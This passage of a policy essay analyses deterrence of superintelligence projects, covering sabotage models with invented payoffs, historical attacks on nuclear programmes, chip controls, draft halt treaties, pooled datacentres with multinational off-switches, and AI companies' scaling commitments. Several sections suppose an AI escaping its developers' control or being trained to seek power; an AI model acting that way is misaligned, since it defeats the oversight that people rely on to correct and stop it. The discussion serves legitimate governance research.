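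Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the upper one, it pauses even if its rival races. Putting numbers into the formulas for two equally capable states gives these results:

| Two equally capable states | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
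| The winner takes 70% | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but racing brings half the speed advantage | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

If C is 1, two equal states in the first row will race. If C is 5, they are in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If C is 10, both pause without needing assurance that the other will.

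The model doesn't include sabotage, but the last row shows roughly what it could add, assuming that attacks remove half the extra speed a state gains by racing. This lowers the upper threshold from 8.9 to 2.2, so a state would pause with much less fear of catastrophe. Sabotage that only slows a project may therefore still deter a state if the delay might let a close rival win and the state is already somewhat afraid of what it is building.

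Suppose the states in the model are unequal, and the leader would win 88% of contests in which both sides made the same choice. The leader would pause once C passed about 1.4, even if its rival kept racing, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between these two values, the leader would have the stronger reason to threaten the laggard, although discussions of MAIM usually involve China threatening an American project.

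Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. This is thin evidence of what the people who would decide believe. Most of it comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump revoked one item, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025.

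### Whether the threatened state would really attack

The would-be saboteur has a calculation of its own. It gains by attacking only if the loss it expects to avert is greater than the expected cost of war:

e × d × L > w × K

Here e is the chance that the attack works, d is the chance that the rival would otherwise succeed, L is the harm the rival's success would do, w is the chance that the attack leads to a major war, and K is the harm that war would do.

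Suppose the attacker puts L at 100 and thinks the target has an even chance of succeeding if left alone, and each side would lose 500 in a major war. For the target, as before, success is worth 100, holding back 0 and a sabotaged project −50. The next table compares three kinds of attack from each side's point of view. The probabilities are again invented.

| Attack | Chance that it works | Chance of major war | Attacker's net gain | Target's payoff if it carries on and suffers the attack |
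|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 1% | +10 | +50 |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 5% | −5 | +15 |
| Missile strikes | 70% | 20% | −65 | −105 |

Covert sabotage is the only attack worthwhile for the attacker, and the target would continue its project anyway. Missile strikes would make the target regret the project, but they would hurt the attacker so much that the target has good reason to think the threat is a bluff. Different numbers would change these results, but the problem remains as long as the attacks most likely to succeed are also the most likely to start a war.

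A sufficiently frightened government can escape it. If the government is certain that its rival will succeed, and expects twice as much harm, all three attacks become worthwhile, with gains of 55, 55 and 40. But the rival will hold back only if it puts the chance of missile strikes at 49% or more, so a desperate government must also make its desperation clear to deter it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments will be so frightened. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. They think a state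 would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI was visibly in an intelligence explosion, but by then the rival would have little time left to change course.

Reassurance can reduce this kind of fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage over other countries. According to the paper, this would be very hard if adversaries were already confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it, but reassurance would be more effective if they were unsure. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI systems' rules that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that it would agree to such tight limits on itself.

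Promises like these reduce L, the harm a rival expects, and so make war less likely. They also weaken the rival's threat of sabotage, which reduces the pressure on the United States to hold back. That would be a good trade if dominance were the only danger, but the promises would not address loss of control, since even a sincere promise from Washington cannot bind an AI that has escaped US control.

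The leading state might also attack first. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, covers wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. A leading state that expected sabotage might prefer to disable its rival's cyber forces or missiles beforehand.

### What sabotage has achieved so far

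No state is publicly known to have attacked another's datacentres to slow its AI research, so the evidence comes from attacks on other programmes. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

A similar loss would barely slow a leading AI project. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. A project growing at that rate would make up an 11% loss in about a month, provided it could still buy chips. Abecassis adds that an attack on hardware would be harder to carry out across datacentres with different equipment and owners, and that operators who noticed it could switch the machines off before it spread.

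Tampering with a training run does not look much more decisive. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can return to the last good copy, losing at worst the work done since then. But sabotage can also destroy trust in the models. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive military work. Dominance would depend on such uses. A false claim might be enough, at least until American engineers could rule it out.

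Bombing does more damage, but its record is still mixed. In two cases it delayed a nuclear programme but left the attackers unable to track part of what they were trying to stop. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Iraq then started a secret nuclear weapons programme, which lasted until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated soon afterwards that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by one to two years, but international inspectors could no longer account for the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

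The American campaign against Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare with MAIM, shows that states do sabotage and bomb projects they consider intolerable. But before 2025, Stuxnet, years of assassinations and explosions, and the threat of attack had not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could, so these cases are weak evidence of whether any state would bomb a datacentre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

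The Iranian missile strikes on Amazon's datacentres, reported by TechRadar, are a closer comparison. They show that datacentres are vulnerable in a war, although a cloud company can move much of its customers' work to other regions.

Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either superpower could do enough damage. In his essay, Mazarr recalls their view that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

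Dispersal, one of the countermeasures that Wildeford and Delaney raised, quickly weakens a threat of sabotage. Suppose an attack on any one site has a 90% chance of success and the project survives if a single site does. With three sites, the chance of stopping it is 0.9³, or 73%. With four it is 66%, just below the 67% that the earlier example required, and with ten it is 35%. But a recursion needs a great deal of computing power, so a project spread over ten sites would not continue unharmed on one of them. The calculation therefore exaggerates the benefit of dispersal as long as leading projects depend on a few giant clusters.

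Delaney considers computing power very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the RAND objection by pointing to the cost of protecting it. Even if nobody attacks, the threat of sabotage diverts money from research to protection. But that is more likely to slow the project than end it, and once the project is protected, it is harder to stop.

In the long run, the threat will probably weaken for another reason. *Against racing to AGI* notes that progress on chips and algorithms does not depend on large clusters in known places, so it would continue during a standoff. The paper expects deterrence to slow AI development but not to halt it permanently. It also notes that states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, even in wartime, and that a leading project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own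 weaknesses. But AI might help attackers just as much, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

In the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, people act as governments and companies in an imagined crisis. Abecassis saw that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. As of April 2025, he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games depend on what their designers believe sabotage can do. Like Root's model of mutual sabotage, the exercises offer little support for the idea that the threat of sabotage would make carrying it out unnecessary.

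### Export controls and sanctions

Economic penalties avoid most of the danger of war, but they deter a state only if they depend on what it does. If a chip embargo lowers a state's payoff by 30 whether or not it attempts a recursion, V, S and M all fall by 30 and the fraction (V − S) / (V − M) does not change. The embargo may slow the state down, but it gives the state no reason to hold back.

If the same penalty falls only on a state that crosses the line, and M starts at −50, then V falls from 100 to 70 and M falls to −80. The chance of sabotage needed to deter the state drops from 0.67 to 0.47. But Bostrom's argument about legal and economic restraints implies that success would make the state powerful enough to ignore sanctions. In that case, V stays at 100 and the chance needed drops only to 0.56.

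A reward can have the same effect. If the other side offers to lift an embargo in return for restraint, and the state values that at 30, S rises to 30 and the threshold is again 0.47. The reward also answers the RAND objection, because a state that halts its project now receives something that an attacked state does not.

American chip controls have mostly worked like the unconditional embargo. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it has never said that it would lift the controls if China renounced a recursion. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to allow them again. China tightened its own controls on rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need, and that autumn the two governments suspended several restrictions in a trade truce. To a Chinese official,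 this record would look like a trade dispute rather than a red line. Washington's November 2026 rules on chips that Chinese customers rent abroad closed a gap in the embargo but did not turn it into a conditional threat.

The controls seem to have had some effect on capability. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States, and NIPP's July 2026 assessment still put China behind in advanced AI hardware. But DeepSeek still surprised American officials in January 2025, and investigators were still looking into chip smuggling in late 2026. As a form of denial, the controls delay China's progress by making each step slower and more expensive.

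Sanctions in other fields have often failed against governments that wanted something badly. The United States and its allies threatened Russia with severe sanctions, but it still invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Iran, by contrast, accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. It began to exceed them in 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions. Iran's case fits the calculation above, since relief gave it a reason to hold back and the American withdrawal took that reason away.

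Superintelligence would be a much larger prize than enriched uranium, so the penalties would have to be larger too. *Against racing to AGI* names severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing limits on AI, but finds few concrete proposals that would probably sway a major power. China and the United States would also find it expensive to punish each other, because each buys things from the other that it cannot quickly replace, and the rare-earth dispute showed that Beijing can retaliate.

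### How sabotage could start a war

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem for the credibility of MAIM, because the victim of an attack can make threats too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to take that risk seriously, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous.

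Mazarr is more worried about the period before any attack. He and his colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. If so, a threat of sabotage would give the leading state a reason to hurry at the most dangerous stage of the project, and its rival a reason to strike before being sure.

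In his view, MAIM also reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on first strikes that succeed, whereas the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could succeed with a first strike. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower e in the attacker's calculation and make war less likely, but it would also remove the vulnerability that is supposed to restrain the leader.

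AI could make a crisis harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, and both sides could expect to win. Taiwan's chip factories make this worse, because the island was already a likely place for a Chinese–American war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish to China if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. A maiming attack would then be part of an existing war and have little to do with deterrence.

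A long standoff might also affect the AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that states facing a hostile rival would want systems that strongly favour their own side and can police the other. Training for that purpose could encourage AIs to seek power. But states would probably train such systems anyway, as the paper acknowledges, and the extra time that deterrence provided could help researchers find better alignment methods.

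Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that a state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence commits something close to an act of war before anyone sabotages it, so the sabotage is proportionate self-defence. They admit that few people yet see it this way, but point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes.

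Norms may well change, but how a victim would react in the meantime remains uncertain. If a Chinese attack on a datacentre killed Americans, the US president would be unlikely to accept China's claim that it was self-defence. The two governments would also see the attack differently if Washington believed the project was medical research and Beijing believed it was an intelligence recursion.

The better argument for deterrence is that an open race is dangerous too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, because states could start sabotaging each other if it were easy enough. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. *Against racing to AGI* compares the danger of nuclear escalation under deterrence with the danger under an open race but cannot determine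 which is greater.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney reached his estimate of about 25% for the whole sequence by multiplying three probabilities:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The first is the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power completely or China no longer being a great power. He puts the chance at 70% because he expects China's awareness of AI to grow, although its leaders may find speculation about decisive advantages hard to accept.

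The second is the chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney thinks the strategic case for doing so is strong, but that China's leaders and institutions might struggle to begin. The third is the chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but he says hawks could win the argument, or Washington might think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

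The result is sensitive to small changes. If each probability is 10 points lower, the product falls to 15%, and if each is 10 points higher, it rises to 39%. The 25% is the chance that a six-month delay happens and the United States also gives way. The second step includes the delay, so by Delaney's figures the chance of a delay, whatever the United States does next, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

Delaney can multiply the probabilities of the steps without assuming they are independent, because he defines each step's probability as conditional on the steps before it. But independence matters if he estimated the figures by considering each government separately, since, as he notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

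The estimate could change if China's decision to act depended on how likely the United States was to back down. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or defiant. A cautious government backs down 90% of the time, and China, sensing this, acts 80% of the time. A defiant one backs down 30% of the time, and China acts 40% of the time. Each step still averages 60%, but the chance that China acts and the United States backs down is 42% instead of 36%, which raises the final estimate from 25% to 29%. If China misjudged the Americans and acted mostly against defiant governments, the estimate would fall to 21%. The error from assuming independence is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in the three probabilities.

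A larger problem is that the chain leaves out the most successful kind of deterrence. If American leaders foresaw that China would attack and that they would back down, Delaney writes, their best strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly. China would then have nothing to sabotage, so the second step would never happen. The estimate mainly covers cases in which the threat fails at first and the attacks succeed. Even then, he leaves open whether the standoff would last for the years or decades that safe development might take, which he thinks depends crucially on verification.

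## Could agreements and shared institutions replace unilateral sabotage?

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself where the red line lies, whether a rival has crossed it and how to respond. Two governments can easily disagree on these questions and fight as a result. An agreement would settle some of them in advance. Dealing with a state that cheats would still require threats, but they could be milder and easier to believe.

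### How an agreement changes the incentives

As described earlier, a state holds back if p > (V − S) / (V − M), where p is the chance that sabotage succeeds and V, S and M are the state's payoffs from success, restraint and a sabotaged project. This condition shows what an agreement can add. The table starts with a state that expects its rival to race ahead if it stops. The values are again invented.

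| What the agreement adds | V | S | M | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the rival keeps racing | 100 | −40 | −50 | 0.93 |
| The rival stops too | 100 | 0 | −50 | 0.67 |
| Members also share benefits worth 30 | 100 | 30 | −50 | 0.47 |
| Members also impose sanctions that cost a cheat 30 | 100 | 30 | −80 | 0.39 |

Even with all of this, the state complies only if it sees a substantial chance of losing the project. If it also fears losing control of its AI, and so values success at 40 instead of 100, the figure in the last row drops to 0.08. Agreements need far less enforcement when governments already fear the technology.

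Agreeing on a trigger and a judge can make a would-be saboteur's threat more believable. In the earlier example, missile strikes left the attacker 65 worse off because they carried a 20% chance of a major war. Suppose both states had signed a text that defined the violation and permitted the strike, and that this cut the chance of war to 5%. The attacker would then gain 10 by striking, so its threat would no longer look like a bluff. The target would still end up 30 worse off than if it had held back.

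However, this relies on a state keeping its promise not to retaliate after it has already broken its promise about AI. The agreement's text might have more influence on other countries, which would have to decide whether to support the attacker or the victim.

### A halt with limits on computing power

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft limits the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a global moratorium.

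| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored sites |

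The upper limit on training compute is below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but developers could not improve them much. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist would not break the rules by accident, and a small hidden cluster would be of little use to someone trying to cheat. Better algorithms would change this quickly. If they brought the threefold yearly gain estimated earlier, the same cluster could, after four years, do in nine days what would have taken two years at the start.

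The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. Medical AI and other specialised work remain unrestricted. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the design, and the limits on computing power depend on it.

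An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus and oversee a technical body. Members would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared sites and register them. A state that another member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

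The consensus rule lets either superpower stop the other's medium-sized training runs by refusing approval, but it also lets each block an inspection of its own hidden site or a ruling against itself. This is a serious gap, because those are the cases where the two superpowers most need an agreed judge. Smaller members have no such veto.

The remaining safeguard, an article on "Protective Actions", lets any member with credible evidence of a violation sabotage the project, seize chips or strike AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. The draft therefore keeps unilateral sabotage between the superpowers and adds rules for it.

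A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it has to hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. A state that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to obey these rules. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

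Members of an agreement could add stronger barriers, such as switches that let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's clusters. They could also build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Destroying all AI chips would be safer still, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but it would also end the use of existing AI.

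### Pooled datacentres with several off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal that extends MAIM, would let frontier development continue under shared control. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, starting with existing training centres. It would develop AI there and give members access for approved uses. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952.

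The organisation could punish a member by cutting its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Separately, a minority of members could switch off a site remotely. The proposal suggests a threshold of around 30%, though it could be higher. With ten members, any three could then stop a dangerous project. A state that wanted to protect its project would need the support of seven of the other nine members, compared with only four if switching off a site took a majority of six.

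A low threshold also lets three members shut down a harmless site, perhaps to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. But they can switch the chips back on, so a mistaken shutdown wastes some work instead of starting a war. This is the main advantage of joint off-switches over MAIM. A reliable switch would stop a project at little risk, so it would matter less whether the threat of using it deterred anyone.

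Engineers would have to build a switch that the host country could not disable, even though its soldiers could enter the building. Current on-chip security is not good enough for that. If a member seized the chips on its territory and left, the others would cut off its access and try the switches. If the switches failed, a determined defector would bring everyone back to the top step of MAIM's escalation ladder, where individual states could bomb the site. The proposal puts the datacentres far from cities for this reason.

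The organisation would also allocate computing power by a quota that took account of population and need, and members would share the technologies its AI developed. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a quota based on population alone would give it four times as much computing power. The United States, which has the most computing power now, would be unlikely to accept that, while China and India might refuse a quota based on present holdings.

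The risk of misuse also depends on what members share. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing access to an AI service carries less of this risk than sharing chips or model weights, because the supplier can withdraw access.

### A single multinational project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would build advanced AI together, share the benefits and forbid all other such projects worldwide. Other writers have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Joint staffing would remove much of the uncertainty that makes MAIM dangerous, because Chinese and American scientists would see the same work every day.

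A member's ability to stop the project would depend on the voting rules. At CERN each member state has one vote. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, tied influence to investment, and an American company began with a 61% share. If the United States had that much control over the only legal superintelligence project, China would have nearly as much reason to fear it as to fear a purely American project.

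Leaving an AI consortium would be more dangerous than leaving a halt agreement, because the departing state would take home scientists who knew how to build the system, and possibly a stolen copy of it. Spain's departure from CERN in 1969 raised little concern, and it rejoined in 1983, but a particle accelerator does not help a country dominate its neighbours. The remaining members of an AI consortium could expel the state from the sites and enforce the ban on outside projects, but the state would still be their most capable rival because the consortium had trained its scientists.

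A joint project ends the race between its members but doesn't make its AI any easier to control. Scher and his colleagues object that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. They would allow a globally monitored project only after alignment researchers had built up a record of success over years. Hendrycks and colleagues also end with joint development, so the two groups disagree more about how to reach it than about whether it should be the goal.

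A smaller project among American allies would be easier to set up but might alarm China. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. An alliance that excluded China would find it very hard to make that promise credible.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, proposed a similar idea. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, license and inspect the rest, and promote peaceful uses. It would also have ended the great powers' veto over penalties. Once the controls worked, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

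Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

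Stalin refused the plan only partly because he feared losing every vote. It would have let inspectors into a secretive country while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge during the transition. During the talks that July, the United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific, and in August it passed a law restricting the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. Stalin also had his own programme, helped by spies inside the American one. He lost little by refusing, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

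An agreement on superintelligence would be easier in some ways than one on atomic bombs. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither superpower would have to give one up or trust the other to do so. The MIRI draft sets the same 120-day deadline for everyone, which avoids part of the quarrel over who goes first. Fear that a superintelligence would escape its owner could also lead both governments to want a halt. Truman and Stalin had no equivalent fear, because an atomic bomb could not escape.

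The dispute over the veto has no such remedy. Baruch wanted to abolish it so that no violator could escape punishment. The MIRI draft gives both superpowers a veto, which makes the agreement easier for Beijing to sign but very hard to enforce against either of them. MSADS removes the veto by letting a minority switch off a site. Its suggested early members include France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, so a Chinese official could conclude, as Stalin did, that the votes would go against his country. A government that expects to catch up within months may also, like Stalin, see little reason to sign.

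### Does the threat have to come first?

Hendrycks and Khoja think treaties are ineffective without force behind them, and they expect deterrence to lead to an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the first claim. It had no inspections, and after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons.

States have also abandoned limits they at first obeyed. Scher and his colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, because it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, left at the end of 1936, and began building the largest battleship in the world in 1937.

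Advocates of a halt reply that threats without an agreed limit are unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, rates the risks of war and of losing control as both low under a coordinated halt. Under threatened sabotage, it rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as medium. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, and the low ones assume that states have already agreed to one, which is the hardest step.

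The two sides are closer than this suggests. Abecassis doubted that sabotage would stop a determined rival, but helped write the agreement's article on Protective Actions. The drafters call deterrence core to the agreement, and they want chips kept in a few declared sites partly because other states could disable them more easily there. Hendrycks and colleagues also want datacentres to stay vulnerable to other states.

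Some advocates of a ban rely on milder penalties. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international prohibition on superintelligence. He suggested export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services against countries that did not join. These measures might restrain a small country, but would probably not be enough against China or the United States.

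The Cold War partly supports the view that fear leads to agreement. The superpowers signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis could have ended in nuclear war, and the treaty came 17 years after the Baruch Plan. If an intelligence recursion takes months or a few years, governments will not have that long to learn from a crisis. It would be safer to negotiate the limit first and keep the threat for enforcement, if governments can be frightened enough to negotiate without a crisis.

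### Could the enforcer become dominant?

An institution that can stop everyone else's AI projects might gain the uncontested power it was supposed to prevent. The danger depends largely on what the institution controls. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have registers of chips and the right to enter buildings, but they would not have a superintelligence.

Scher and his colleagues admit that governments could use the monitoring of chips and researchers for repression. They argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. In their draft, either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors may not take data out of a training site, and members get access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees.

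These rules protect the United States and China from the institution and from each other, but they protect everyone else much less. The two countries make up the Council and can amend the agreement by themselves. The technical body can also permit training above the limit for work it considers safe, as long as neither country objects. If the two countries decided to build a superintelligence together, no other member could vote to stop them.

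The danger is greater with pooled datacentres or a single consortium, because the institution would run the most capable AI in the world. MSADS would allow the institution to use that AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss them, and a large enough minority of states could force a pause. Members would also keep their missiles outside its control, as a last resort if someone captured the institution.

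But all these checks work only while the members are stronger than the organisation. Bostrom's point about legal sanctions also applies to missiles, since an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore or disable them. Members would have to use the off-switch before the AI reached that point, so they would need to know when it was getting close.

### What governments have agreed to so far

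By late 2026 neither superpower had publicly accepted anything like these designs. The September incident channel and dialogue and the November understanding on military decisions do not limit how much computing power either country may use for training or let either inspect the other's datacentres. Washington's tighter chip rules of November move away from sharing benefits.

Miotti reports in Persuasion that the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. He concedes that there was "minimal appetite" in Washington for international cooperation.

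Support for a ban came mostly from people who could not commit either government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. Miotti names Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among those who called for a ban. He also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction risk and called for binding limits.

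Scher and his colleagues expected this lack of political will, and they propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one such measure. Each government could next declare its largest datacentres. Satellites can already find these sites, so the declarations would reveal few secrets, and each side could check the other's list.

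## Can companies, domestic factions and AI systems be deterred too?

A threat from Beijing can influence an American AI company only through Washington. The company's executives may doubt that anyone would attack them, and they may not tell their own government how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Threats between states do little to stop a president or general who uses AI to seize power at home, and they cannot deter an AI that has escaped its developers. Deterring these actors would take penalties aimed at people inside the country or at the AI itself.

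### Promises that companies make to themselves

So far, the main tripwires for AI companies are their own if-then commitments to take precautions once a model can do something dangerous. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that a developer whose precautions are not ready in time must delay the model's release and, if necessary, its development. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

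In his example, the tripwire is a model that could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model could do this, its developer must ensure that any version it offers reliably withholds such help, and must guard the weights well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

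No company can directly test whether its model could help amateurs build weapons, since the proper experiment would have them build real ones. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes applying the protections early, once tests suggest that the capability is close.

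People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can all accept such a rule, because it places little burden on companies if the capability never appears. It is a weak deterrent, because the company has to monitor itself, decide whether it has crossed the line and impose its own penalty. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also described "escape clauses", which would let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can release all the others from their commitments.

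### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for help with weapons, though it could still release the model that day. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause, which would have been a much greater burden than the protections.

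Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt a model's training once it became capable enough, until the company was sure the model was safe. The new rule allows more flexible responses. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company would therefore not have to stop in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

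A personal post from inside Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought these commitments were binding. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it will not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that taking back a promise does harm even when the reasons are strong. Part of the harm is that governments and rivals have less reason to believe the company's next promise.

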